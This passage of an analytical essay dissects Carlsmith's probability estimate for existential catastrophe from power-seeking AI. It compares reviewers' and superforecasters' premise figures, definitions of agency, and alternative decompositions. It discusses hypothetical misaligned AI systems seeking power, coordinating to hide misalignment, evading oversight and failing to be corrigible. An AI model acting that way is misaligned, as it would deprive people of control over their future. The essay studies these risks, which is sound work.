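Even in Thorstad's case, doubts about incentives explain little of the low total. If he raised his 20% for incentives to Carlsmith's 80%, his estimate would go from about 1 in 4.5 million to about 1 in 1.1 million. If he kept the 20% but adopted Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty and 40% for disempowerment, his estimate would be about 0.7%, some 32,000 times his actual one.

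### What changes if feasibility and incentives are certain

Wallace's estimate rises the most when feasibility and incentives are both treated as certain, from about 2% to about 21%. Most of the rise comes from feasibility. He gives it 10%, so making it certain multiplies his total by ten. He gives incentives 80%, so making them certain multiplies it by only 1.25. Carlsmith's summary of the review mentions longer timelines, meaning that Wallace expects such systems later than Carlsmith does.

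That is mostly a doubt about the date, which becomes a low probability because the argument sets a deadline of 2070. Somebody who was sure that people would build APS systems in 2090 would have to give premise 1 a very low probability, even though they would see the risk as postponed rather than reduced. Attributing all of Wallace's 12.5-fold rise to agency would therefore seriously overstate how much agency matters.

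The fivefold rise in Aschenbrenner's estimate, from 0.5% to 2.6%, has the same source. Feasibility accounts for a factor of four and incentives for a factor of 1.25. The higher estimate is still well below the 9.9% that Carlsmith would reach on the same assumptions.

Incentives matter more than feasibility for Nanda and Anonymous 1. Setting premise 2, the incentives premise, to 100% would double both totals, from 9% to 18% for Nanda and from about 2.3% to 4.5% for Anonymous 1. No other reviewer's total would rise by as many percentage points as Nanda's from this change. Agency can therefore matter a good deal to one person's estimate even if it explains very little of the disagreement in the group.

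Even if feasibility and incentives were both certain, Thorstad's total would still be negligible, at about 1 in 680,000. At the other end of the range, Lifland and Kokotajlo already regard incentives as 90% likely, so treating them as certain would raise their totals only slightly.

Even if all the reviewers were certain that APS systems will be feasible and that developers will have strong incentives to build them, their estimates would still be far apart. Leaving out Thorstad, the totals from multiplying each reviewer's premise probabilities range from 0.4% to 44%, a ratio of about 108. With both premises certain, they would range from 1.7% to 63%, a ratio of about 37. Most of that narrowing would come from agreement about feasibility, since certainty about incentives alone would only reduce the ratio to about 96.

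### Why five reviewers doubted the incentives

Thorstad, Nanda, Levinstein and the two anonymous reviewers all put premise 2 below Carlsmith's 80%. In Carlsmith's summaries of their main objections, only Anonymous 1 gives a clear commercial reason, which is that demand for machine-learning products might slow down. If it did, developers would have less to gain from building any advanced system, including an APS system.

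This objection was reasonable at the time, but it concerns AI in general and gives no reason to expect people to prefer tools to agents. It could be correct if AI companies sold fewer products than their investors had hoped, even if most of those products were agents.

Thorstad and Anonymous 2 both had trouble with the definition of an APS system. Thorstad wanted it to be clearer how much strategic awareness the argument required, and Anonymous 2 wanted more discussion of the present and future technology around such systems. A reader who thought the argument required a lot of strategic awareness could sensibly give a lower figure for incentives. A company has a much more obvious reason to want software that can plan a delivery route than software that understands what would happen if it gained power over the company.

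Levinstein's main objections, as Carlsmith summarises them, concern later steps in the argument. Levinstein wanted more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned systems, and to the advantages people have besides intelligence. He also pointed out that humans are not especially power-seeking, which is a difficulty for the view that intelligence and the pursuit of power naturally go together. Another of his concerns, that people might voluntarily hand power to AI systems, would increase the risk.

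One of Nanda's other objections points towards more risk. He thought Carlsmith's discussion of deployment relied too much on people rationally weighing pros and cons, and too little on their biases. A biased developer might release a dangerous system that a careful one would hold back. Nanda's estimates for alignment difficulty and disempowerment are also both much higher than Carlsmith's, so his 50% shouldn't be read as a sign that he thought Carlsmith was exaggerating the danger.

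### Doubts about agency in the later premises

A low share for premise 2 isn't enough to show how much agency matters, because the reviewers' doubts about agents also affect their answers on other premises. Garfinkel is the clearest example. Carlsmith drew on Garfinkel's unpublished work for the case against strong incentives, yet Garfinkel put the probability of those incentives at 80%, the same as Carlsmith. They differed most on alignment difficulty, where Garfinkel gave 15% and Carlsmith 40%.

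Part of Garfinkel's explanation in *Alignment report reviewer questions* is that the planner might be a collection of AI systems, as in Carlsmith's example of the automated chief executive. Garfinkel's own example is the International Space Station, which thousands of people with different skills have helped develop, using many pieces of software. AI systems might one day do that sort of work as a network of distinct parts.

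Garfinkel thought this could change where the danger comes from. If the problem was how people had connected the parts, the flaws that training leaves in individual models would matter less, and so would the difficulty of understanding what goes on inside a neural network. Keeping people at certain points in the process would be a more promising safeguard. He was more optimistic about a world in which power-seeking emerged only from the whole system, although he said this view wasn't robust.

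Carlsmith agreed with much of this. He said Google is in some sense an agent, but people who predict its behaviour as if it were a very large human would often be wrong. He also objected to Garfinkel that developers may be unable to build a complicated system entirely from simple, well-understood parts, for the same reason they use machine learning: they can't write out by hand how to do basic cognitive tasks. Much of the useful thinking would then happen inside the parts. Developers might still limit what each part does, for instance by stopping it from looking far ahead.

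This exchange bears on how much the estimates depend on agency because both men accept that planning systems are likely. They disagree about how dangerous a particular kind of planning system would be, and in the six-premise argument that disagreement falls under alignment difficulty.

Garfinkel found instrumental convergence the least convincing part of the argument. He thought this might be partly because he was uneasy about treating an AI system as having "objectives" at all. He changed his views most in response to the part of Carlsmith's report about why people might use systems they know to be misaligned.

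Thorstad has since taken the objection to instrumental convergence much further. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he challenges the mathematical results offered as support for the idea that AI systems will seek power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis and that none of the thesis's leading defences establishes one. If he is right, the case for catastrophe would fail even if people built enormous numbers of agents. This fits his figures as a reviewer, which were far more extreme on alignment difficulty than on incentives.

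Aschenbrenner's doubts concern even later premises, those about disempowerment and catastrophe. He gave them 20% and 50%, compared with Carlsmith's 40% and 95%. He expected an APS system to emerge in a world already full of other advanced AI, so that if it "starts wreaking havoc", other systems and institutions could keep it in check. He compared it to China and Amazon, which are powerful and not aligned with humanity as a whole, but have competitors and regulators.

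Carlsmith replied that chimpanzees have very little power over their future, even though humans compete with each other and no single human rules the world. Many misaligned AI systems could likewise leave humans without power, even if the systems kept one another in check. Aschenbrenner's argument works only if humans and the tools they control remain competitive.

Aschenbrenner thought language models and very capable narrow systems would give people "ample 'firepower'" against APS systems, including specialised programs for defending against hackers. Carlsmith doubted this because being able to plan and understand the strategic situation might give APS systems a systematic advantage in science, persuasion, hacking and other areas that matter for power. He called this assumption highly plausible but not guaranteed, and observed that its being false would affect the premise about incentives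 as well as those about correcting failures.

Disempowerment, like premise 4, is therefore tied to incentives. Someone who became convinced that planning gave a large competitive advantage should raise both the 80% for incentives and the 40% for disempowerment. So the 1% to 9% share measures only disagreement about the incentives premise. Disagreement about agency more broadly is probably larger, but the reviews don't contain enough detail to estimate how much larger.

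Some of Aschenbrenner's other arguments don't depend on agency. He thought governments could restrict a dangerous system's access to computing power, if necessary by using the navy to stop shipments of chips. Carlsmith answered that training takes the most computing power, so an already trained system may need only a small fraction of the world's supply to be a serious threat.

Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith also disagreed about how likely many AI systems are to go wrong together. Aschenbrenner found it implausible that the systems would all be misaligned in a similar way and cooperate to hide it. Carlsmith did not assume cooperation. He reasoned that if nobody had worked out how to align APS systems, everyone who built one would build a misaligned one. Aschenbrenner said that research on coordinated deception, or on the possibility of a sudden jump in AI capabilities, could substantially change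 his estimate.

### The superforecasters accepted agency and gave a lower total

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to superforecasters. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, initiated the project in 2022. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy took over the funding with a contract of $231,000.

The superforecasters filled in nearly the same form as the earlier reviewers. They first worked alone, and then Good Judgment moved the questions to a platform where they and other superforecasters could challenge each other and revise their answers. It reopened the questions for a last round in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's latest forecast. Some participants were AI experts, but all were chosen for their forecasting ability.

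| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Carlsmith's running product | Superforecasters' running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| 4. Great damage | 65% | 25% | 13.5% | 10.4% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

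The superforecasters gave each of the first three premises a higher probability than Carlsmith did, and the product of their three probabilities is twice his. They made their estimates after two more years of AI progress, which may explain some of their greater confidence about feasibility and incentives.

The superforecasters' overall estimate was still 1%, against Carlsmith's 5%. (Multiplying their median answers for the individual premises gives only 0.2%, because the median for the whole argument need not equal the product of the medians for its parts.) If they were certain about feasibility and incentives, the multiplied figure would rise by a factor of only 1.4, to about 0.3%, compared with a factor of 1.9 for Carlsmith. Doubt about agency therefore lowers their figure proportionally even less than it lowers his.

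Carlsmith's and the superforecasters' estimates are still close after premise 4. The superforecasters' medians imply about a 10% chance that misaligned, power-seeking systems will do more than a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. The estimates differ much more on whether such a disaster would grow into permanent disempowerment, to which Carlsmith gave a 40% chance and the superforecasters 5%. The superforecasters expected APS systems and thought that aligning them would probably be much harder than building attractive but misaligned ones, but they were still very confident that humanity would not permanently lose control.

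The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, but only a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by then. Carlsmith pointed out that these answers are technically compatible, since a system can outperform the best humans at some powerful tasks without being general, but he questioned whether that justified so large a gap. If the superforecasters had used 40% for feasibility as well, the product of their estimates would fall to about 0.1%. They also gave a 6% chance that out-of-control general AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200, assuming it arrived by 2070. Multiplying that by the 40% chance of its arrival gives 2.4%, over a much longer period than the 1% estimate covers.

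Carlsmith did not move his estimate far towards the superforecasters'. The arguments he had read in their reviews hadn't changed his mind much, and he was unsure how far to defer to numbers alone, especially on long-range questions, where superforecasters have less of a track record. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he does.

He did become somewhat more sceptical of his own reasoning. He reasoned that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, lower numbers had to make him at least a little less worried. But he did not think this settled how much less worried he should be. Part of forecasting skill may lie in knowing how much weight to give familiar arguments, and a written review might not show that skill.

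Carlsmith was least willing to defer to the superforecasters on premise 6, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. This is largely a question about ethics, and a good record of predicting elections or wars does little to qualify someone to answer it. That argument is persuasive, but it explains only part of the difference between the estimates. If the superforecasters' 40% for premise 6 became Carlsmith's 95%, their multiplied total would rise from 0.2% to 0.5%, about a tenth of his. Most of the remaining difference comes from the 5% they gave to permanent disempowerment, a forecast about whether people could regain control after a disaster.

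## How does the figure change with the line drawn between agents and weakly agentic systems?

The reviewers and superforecasters all gave probabilities for the same premises, but they may not have had the same systems in mind. An APS system has to be very capable, make plans and understand how power would help it, and all three are matters of degree. One person may picture a single machine with its own goals, and another may picture linked software on the scale of a company. They could expect the same future and still give different probabilities that people will build "APS systems".

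### Which systems Carlsmith counts

Carlsmith models agentic planning on an ordinary kind of human thinking, such as planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it. Pulling a hand away from a hot stove, by contrast, is more like a reflex. A system qualifies, whatever algorithm it uses, if it comes close enough to choosing actions for their expected results that people can predict its behaviour by assuming it does.

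Some quite modest systems meet this standard. MuZero learns a model of a game, such as chess or an Atari game, and uses the model to plan its moves, so *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* classes it as an agentic planner. Planning can also be episodic, so a system might plan only when given a task and have no objectives the rest of the time. It might even plan only how to divide up its own computing effort. The table shows how Carlsmith's definition applies to these and other cases.

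| System | Agentic planning? | Strategic awareness? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat or forest fire | No | No |
| AlphaGo | Yes | No, because it models only the Go board |
| Self-driving car of 2021 | Probably | Probably not |
| Text predictor like GPT-3 | Unclear | Only if it plans with a broad enough model of the world |
| Program that writes business plans but has no objective | No | No, because it doesn't use what it knows to plan |
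| Question-answering system that plans its research | Yes | Depends on its model of the world |
| Modules that together do a chief executive's planning | Yes, as a group | Yes, as a group |

The program that writes business plans and the question-answering system could look identical to a customer, since both return a document on request, but only one chooses its output to achieve an objective. Carlsmith doesn't assume that this difference is easy to detect, and he notes that it may not be possible to tell from GPT-3's text whether it plans. A forecaster who classifies systems by what they do for users would probably call both of them tools, while Carlsmith would count one as a planner.

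Carlsmith deliberately set a loose capability requirement. It includes weaker systems, some of which might not be very threatening even in large numbers, because he doubts that any threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger. He prefers a stricter threshold, under which machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. Using it would lower the probability of premise 1, that APS systems become feasible, but it should also raise the probabilities of the later premises, because the systems that still qualified would be more dangerous.

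### Two meanings of planning

Garfinkel had the most detailed objections to the definition. He sees planning as one way for a system to improve its policy, the rule that turns its inputs into actions. A system can improve its policy by trying things in the real world or by using a simulation to predict what would happen. People tend to call the second method planning when the simulation is inside the system, as when AlphaGo plays out possible moves before choosing one.

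On this account, some neural networks can't plan however large they get. Garfinkel gave the example of a feedforward network, in which information passes through once, in one direction. If its weights are frozen, it can't get better at anything without more training. Carlsmith answered that such a network could still simulate the results of several actions and pick one, which he would call planning. He cares about how the system reaches a particular decision, whether or not its general policy changes.

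Garfinkel thought the best evidence of planning emerging by itself would be models that did dramatically better when they had more time to think. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, now do this. It is therefore easier to call current systems planners under his definition than it was when he wrote.

Garfinkel and Carlsmith also had different reasons for thinking that planning matters. Garfinkel imagined a Bond villain who had to learn to take over the world by trial and error, the way people learn to ride a bike. Somebody would spot the early attempts and stop them, but a villain who could rehearse in a simulation that nobody else understood would avoid this. Carlsmith's main reason was that a system that plans with a good model of the world can notice that power would help it.

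If Garfinkel is right, separating planners that people can inspect from those they can't may be more useful than separating planners from other systems. A system with a hand-written simulation might be fairly safe even though it plans constantly.

Garfinkel and Carlsmith's disagreement is hard to see in their numbers because both gave the same probability to strong incentives. Garfinkel thought that learning alone could in principle produce any useful behaviour, given enough experience, and that planning mainly makes reaching the same standard far more efficient. Carlsmith thinks that some tasks basically require planning, such as landing on a new planet and working out, by a deadline, how to build a car from the materials there.

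### Narrower and simpler definitions

Garfinkel proposed replacing the three properties with one test, under which a system counts as APS if it can accurately predict that certain actions would probably give it great and lasting power over its users. This is simpler, but it excludes systems that would have been powerful in 2021 yet would face much better defences by the time they exist. Carlsmith wanted to include those, which is why he measures capability against the world of 2021. The test also includes systems that can work out how to seize power but don't use their plans to pursue anything, which Carlsmith wanted to exclude.

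Garfinkel also suggested a definition that would exclude loose networks of thousands of separate models, which could be discussed as a secondary topic. He expected a good deal of modularity and thought institutions might be a better comparison for these networks than human minds. Carlsmith was reluctant to exclude them. He worried that readers would say AI will be modular and conclude that none of his concerns apply. He thought modularity might make some problems easier without removing all the risk. He also did not think modularity was important in itself. A single neural network might turn out to have specialised parts, but this would matter only if it helped people understand or control the network.

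Even a definition limited to unified systems would include some unthreatening ones. Garfinkel's example is a couch potato who stays in playing video games, runs the odd errand, and considers going to the gym but decides against it. This person plans and understands what power is, but isn't what most people imagine when they read about strategically aware agents. Garfinkel thought that talk of "objectives" leads readers to picture something single-minded, which makes harmless behaviour seem harder to produce than it is.

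Carlsmith agreed that the couch potato is a strategically aware planner, but said that most couch potatoes would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars. They don't seek power partly because it usually takes a lot of effort. He was more worried about a couch potato who was also far better than any human at science, hacking and persuasion, and who might gain power with little effort. This is a good reply, but Carlsmith weakened it by adding that some excellent human scientists are rather like couch potatoes. It doesn't seem hard to imagine making them better at science without making them much hungrier for power.

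### How much strategic awareness?

Carlsmith's rough test for strategic awareness, which includes questions about computing power and shutdown, allows for many borderline cases. A system might understand that it can't finish a task if somebody turns it off, but have no idea how to acquire money or allies, so it would pass only part of the test.

Thorstad and Lifland both asked for more clarity about strategic awareness, but their estimates on incentives were at opposite ends of the range, with Thorstad at 20% and Lifland at 90%. So vagueness in the definition doesn't push everybody's estimate in the same direction. Different readings of the term may explain some of the gap, but we can't tell how much from their answers. Thorstad's later objection, to instrumental convergence, depends much less on where the line is drawn between agents and weakly agentic systems.

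The second anonymous reviewer complained that Carlsmith's framing neglects the correlation between catastrophes from misaligned AI and catastrophes from people misusing it. The same complaint applies to any line between agents and other systems, however sharply it is defined. A society that carelessly releases dangerous agents may also be careless with dangerous tools, so evidence about one risk is often evidence about the other.

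### Evidence that wording moves forecasts

Because "strategic awareness" was ambiguous, one superforecaster answered every question twice, once for each of two definitions. Carlsmith found that this distorted the group's median, so he replaced the two sets of answers with their averages.

The averages limit how far apart the two answers can have been. The average for feasibility was 91.5%, and neither answer could be above 100%, so neither could be below 83% and they differed by at most 17 percentage points. The average for incentives was 89%, which allows a gap of at most 22 points. For alignment difficulty it was 49%, which allows almost any gap. The average overall estimate was only about 0.1%, so this forecaster's estimate can't have been much above 0.2% under either definition. This is direct evidence that the meaning of strategic awareness affects forecasts, but it comes from one person,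 and the effect on feasibility and incentives was moderate at most.

The whole panel's answers show a larger but less relevant gap, with 80% for APS systems becoming feasible by 2070 and 40% for artificial general intelligence (AGI) existing by then. Carlsmith's decision to include weaker systems probably explains part of the gap. The difference between "feasible" and "existing" may explain another part, since something can be feasible to build without having been built.

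Superforecasters in a separate tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, produced a gap of similar size. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, they gave a 50% chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060. A follow-up survey gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, despite the extra ten years. It used a demanding definition of AGI, which required cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. Different people may have answered the survey, which could account for some of the drop.

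The questions behind these two larger gaps differ mainly in how capable the AI has to be and how much it has to change the world, so neither gap isolates the effect of agency. The gaps show that forecasts can halve, or fall further, when a definition changes, but not that a stricter definition of agency would have the same effect.

### Three futures and two lines

An invented example shows what happens to an estimate when only the line moves. Suppose that AI develops in one of three ways, and that an author gives each of them a probability and a risk of catastrophe:

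| Future | Probability | Risk in that future | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agents | 40% | 12% | 4.8% |
| Modular or weak agents | 30% | 4% | 1.2% |
| Tools | 30% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Total | 100% | – | 6.3% |

For simplicity, we assume that agents cause every catastrophe in a future that counts as agentic. The residual risk is then the risk from the remaining futures. A narrow definition of agents includes only strong agents, while a broad one also includes modular and weak agents.

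| | Narrow line | Broad line |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the agency premise | 40% | 70% |
| Risk if the premise is true | 12% | 8.6% |
| Risk if the premise is false | 2.5% | 1% |
| Agentic part of the estimate | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| Residual risk | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Total | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Factor if the premise were certain | 1.9 | 1.4 |

Counting weakly agentic systems as agents makes the agency premise more likely but makes agentic futures less dangerous on average, because it adds milder cases. The agentic part of the estimate still grows, since it now includes the 1.2 points from modular and weak agents. The residual falls to a fifth of its former size, although the estimated risk from tools hasn't changed.

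The two agentic figures always differ by the amount of risk that the disputed future contributes. The difference would be larger for someone who, like Garfinkel, expects a lot of modularity. If strong agents had a probability of 20% and modular or weak agents 50%, with the same risks as before, the figure would be 2.4% with the narrow line and 4.4% with the broad line.

Two authors with the same beliefs could therefore publish 4.8% and 6.0% and seem to disagree about the danger of agents. Authors who do disagree could also publish the same figure. If an author who uses the narrow line thinks strong agents carry a 15% risk instead of 12%, the agentic part rises to 6.0%, the same as the broad figure, but this author's total is 7.5% instead of 6.3%.

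Combining figures from different authors is no more reliable. Adding the agentic figure from the narrow definition to the residual from the broad one gives 5.1%, which leaves out modular and weak agents. Adding the agentic figure from the broad definition to the residual from the narrow one gives 7.5%, because it counts those systems twice.

A figure for the agentic part alone can't be compared across authors unless their definitions match. Totals are safer to compare if they cover the same outcome and period, but the product of Carlsmith's six premises covers only the agentic part. Under his definition, modules that jointly plan with strategic awareness are an APS system, but systems that plan only weakly or don't understand power are not, so only part of the disputed future would count. In the example, that would give a figure between 4.8% and 6.0%. A reviewer who read "APS system" more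 strictly or loosely than he does would get a different figure in that range, even if they agreed with him about the future.

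## Would a different breakdown of the argument give agency a different weight?

Carlsmith's six premises are one way to split up the argument for catastrophe. Other authors use two, three or four steps, and some never ask separately whether advanced AI systems will be agents. The choice of steps could change the overall probability estimate, because people may answer a question differently when it is divided into parts. It also determines whether doubt about agency is estimated separately or included in the estimate for another step.

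### The multiple-stage objection

Yudkowsky thinks estimates like Carlsmith's commit the "multiple stage fallacy". Someone can make almost any event look unlikely by listing many stages it supposedly has to pass through, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying. Carlsmith discusses the objection in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* and accepts that it could apply to his estimate.

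Part of the problem is that people find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. Suppose a forecaster sees an even chance that planning gives AI systems a huge advantage over other software. If it does, she gives strong incentives a 95% chance and permanent disempowerment a 55% chance. If it doesn't, she gives them 65% and 25%. Her averages are 80% and 40%, the same as Carlsmith's numbers. But learning that the incentives are strong should make her think planning probably does give that advantage, which raises her figure for disempowerment to about 43%. If she sticks with 40%, her overall estimate will be about 7% too low. That error is small, but similar links between other premises would add to it.

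People also avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who is nearly sure of six premises but gives each only 90% will end up with 53% for the whole argument, whereas giving each 98% would yield 89%. With ten premises at 90%, the total would fall to 35%.

Finally, Carlsmith's conclusion may be true even if one of his premises is false. *A model based approach to AI existential risk*, a post from the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project, turns his premises into an interactive model. Participants at a workshop on the model found that his premise about a trillion dollars of damage fitted some takeover scenarios badly. AI systems might gain power quietly, through manipulation and economic pressure, or people might hand it to them legally, without an expensive disaster happening first.

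Soares is one of the critics who would list the conditions for survival instead of the conditions for catastrophe. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he agrees that the risk is at least 5% but calls that number "much too low". He has argued elsewhere that many things must all go right for humanity to survive. On that view, each extra condition makes catastrophe more likely.

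Carlsmith replies that using very few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to happen. Some outcomes do need many conditions, and a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. He adds that his six premises match his main uncertainties, and that he would be much less worried if he learned that one of them was false.

The reply works well for agency, because a person who answers the single question "Will AI take over by 2070?" may picture an agent without asking whether anybody will build one. The objection is still a good reason to check each number for excessive caution. But the premise about incentives can't account for most of the error, since raising it to 100% would bring Carlsmith's total only to 6.4%.

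### Do people give higher numbers when asked directly?

If the objection is right, people's overall estimates should tend to be higher than the product of the probabilities they give the premises. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates collected both kinds of estimate from 42 people interested in the subject, 14 of whom considered themselves experts to some degree. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises but assumed that somebody had already invented AGI. The table shows the results alongside two cases from the earlier reviews and forecasts.

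| Source | Premises multiplied | Overall estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% | 1.5 |
| Superforecasters, medians | 0.2% | 1% | 4.8 |
| Bates's respondents, averages | 18.7% | 23.2% | 1.2 |
| Bates's self-described experts, averages | 29.6% | 39.1% | 1.3 |

The gap always goes in the direction the objection predicts, but the group figures are weak evidence because a group's medians can show a gap even if every member multiplies correctly. For example, three forecasters might give two premises probabilities of 20% and 90%, 90% and 20%, and 20% and 20%. Multiplying each forecaster's answers gives 18%, 18% and 4%, with a median of 18%. But the median for each premise is 20%, so multiplying the medians gives 4%. The superforecasters' fivefold gap could have arisen in the same way. Some of them may also have reached their overall estimates by multiplying.

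Multiplying averages causes a similar problem when worried people give high answers to every premise. If one person gives two premises 90% each and another gives them 10% each, both premises average 50%, and multiplying those averages gives 25%. Multiplying each person's own answers first gives 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Bates multiplied the averages, so this effect, rather than biased thinking, may explain some of the gap in the survey.

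Kokotajlo's numbers avoid this difficulty because they come from one person. His probabilities for the six premises have a geometric average of 87%, and an average of 93% would have been enough to give his overall estimate of 65%. Slight caution at each step could therefore explain the gap between that estimate and the product of his six probabilities, although the estimate may also include catastrophes that don't fit the premises. Raising Carlsmith's 5.1% by the same ratio would give 7.6%, still below the figure of more than 10% that Carlsmith adopted in 2022.

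Bates's survey also shows that a breakdown can easily leave out agency. Respondents gave the premise about incentives an average probability of 97.2%, far above Carlsmith's 80%. But the question was about incentives to build "AGI systems" and use them for real tasks, and it mentioned neither planning nor strategic awareness. Someone who expected companies to sell highly capable tools rather than agents could agree with it completely. Raising this premise to 100% would increase the multiplied total by only 3%, from 18.7% to 19.2%, while doing the same with Carlsmith's version would increase his total by 25%. The 3% figure is little evidence of how much agency matters, because the survey never asked about agency.

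### Three premises instead of six

Carlsmith tried to correct for the number of premises by writing a shorter version:

1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems by 2070: 65%.
2. Building aligned ones will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy: 35%.
3. Deployed, misaligned systems will disempower humans on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe: 20%.

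These multiply to 4.6%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. He also rewrote the argument with premises about things going well, and again got about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. He doubted that these exercises removed much bias, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. The similar results therefore test his consistency more than they provide independent evidence for 5%.

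The shorter version has no premise about incentives, so Carlsmith includes his doubt about them in the premise about alignment difficulty. He lowered that estimate from 40% to 35%, reasoning that if nobody has a strong incentive to build APS systems, a misaligned one is less likely to look attractive enough to deploy.

The two versions together imply a number that Carlsmith never states. Let x be the probability of the alignment premise when APS systems are feasible but the incentives to build them are not strong. Then

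0.35 = 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × x

so x = 15%. On these numbers, weak incentives make the alignment premise much less likely but don't rule it out. The 15% is very sensitive to rounding, however. If the 35% really stood for anything from 34% to 36%, x could be anywhere from 10% to 20%.

This allows a rough estimate of the risk that the six premises leave out when incentives are weak. If the later premises kept the same probabilities as before, such worlds would add

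0.65 × 0.20 × 0.15 × (0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95) = 0.5%

and bring the total to about 5.6%. Making strong incentives certain would then raise it to 6.4%, a factor of 1.14 instead of 1.25. The true addition is probably smaller than half a point, since people with little reason to build APS systems would presumably deploy fewer of them. It is also still risk from APS systems, so it gives no estimate of the risk from tools.

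The two estimates are slightly inconsistent. Every scenario in which all six premises are true also satisfies the shorter argument, so the shorter argument should give at least 5.1%, but it gives 4.6%. To be consistent, its last premise would have to be at least 22.6% rather than 20%. The half-point gap between the results is trivial if both are called "about 5%", but it is as large as the increase that weak incentives might add, so Carlsmith's numbers are too imprecise to establish an effect that small.

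*A model based approach to AI existential risk* suggests merging the premises further, by replacing those about feasibility and incentives with an estimate of when people will develop AGI and combining the last three into the chance of a takeover by a misaligned system. This may suit someone who thinks power-seeking follows naturally from AGI. But participants in the workshop pointed out that many sceptics might expect AGI and still doubt that anyone would build APS systems. Under this breakdown, these sceptics would have to lower their takeover estimate to reflect that doubt, and readers could mistake the lower estimate for confidence that alignment is easy.

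### Breakdowns with no agency premise

Some authors start from a different list of steps altogether. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, use an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, which could happen in four ways:

- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers stop AI systems from becoming powerful enough.
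- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make them powerful enough.
- *Alignment*: powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- *Oversight*: some powerful systems have dangerous goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four ways of surviving fail. The three philosophers calculate the probability of destruction for several imaginary forecasters, who give each way of surviving a probability assuming the earlier ones have failed.

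| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They reject the strong optimist's numbers as unreasonable and conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". Even someone who gave the two plateaus a combined probability of 80% would need to be 75% confident in alignment or oversight to get the risk down to 5%. These results aren't comparable with Carlsmith's, because they cover a few thousand years and count extinction, the loss of human autonomy, and a drastic, lasting fall in population as destruction.

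Starting from survival changes who has to defend a story about the future, but the calculation still multiplies the probabilities of four failures, so the multiple-stage objection applies here too. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne mention that one could add a category for other ways of surviving. If the moderate optimist also gave that category 50%, the risk would halve to 3.1%.

Agency matters mainly in Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's argument against alignment. They argue that AI companies want to sell AI workers, and that an effective worker needs the goal of helping its employer succeed over the long term. Because companies compete with one another, systems with such goals will come into conflict with people. Their argument also relies on instrumental convergence. Both points assume systems that pursue goals over time, so they have little force when applied to a tool that only answers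 questions.

A reader who doubts the agency premise would have to raise one of two probabilities. Some sceptics think that scaling up language models will never produce the ability to plan, and they would raise the probability of a technical plateau. A reader who thinks that people could build systems that plan but won't need them would raise the probability of alignment, since a system without goals can't have the goal of destroying humanity.

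A powerful tool doesn't fit easily in the alignment category, though, because a terrorist could still use it. The paper's account of technical plateaus covers this problem, since a plateau must rule out systems capable of destroying humanity through misuse as well as through their own actions. But its discussion of alignment and oversight is about systems with dangerous goals. A reader who counted every scenario in which AI systems are tools as a success for alignment would leave misuse out of the total.

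Moving agency into another category doesn't make it less important. Suppose the moderate optimist's 50% estimate for alignment includes a 20% chance that powerful AI systems will have no goals of their own. If these systems were certain to be agents, the chance of alignment failing would rise from 50% to 62.5%, and the total risk from 6.25% to 7.8%. Making Carlsmith's 80% premise certain would raise his total by the same factor of 1.25, because an 80% factor has the same effect on a product wherever it appears. This assumes that the risk without agents is zero.

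Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use four probabilities but don't simply multiply them all:

p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

- p1 is the probability that transformative AI arrives within a chosen period, meaning that machines can do every economically valuable task better than people.
- p2 is the probability that it then takes over the most important decisions and humans can no longer interfere.
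- p3 is the probability that its goals are misaligned with human flourishing.
- p4 is the probability that a system with good goals at the start is not *corrigible*, so that it fails to correct those goals when new information shows that they need to change.

If all four probabilities are 50%, misalignment from the start contributes 12.5% and later failure adds 6.25%, for a total of about 19%. Including a separate route partly addresses the complaint that a chain of premises misses other paths to the same outcome.

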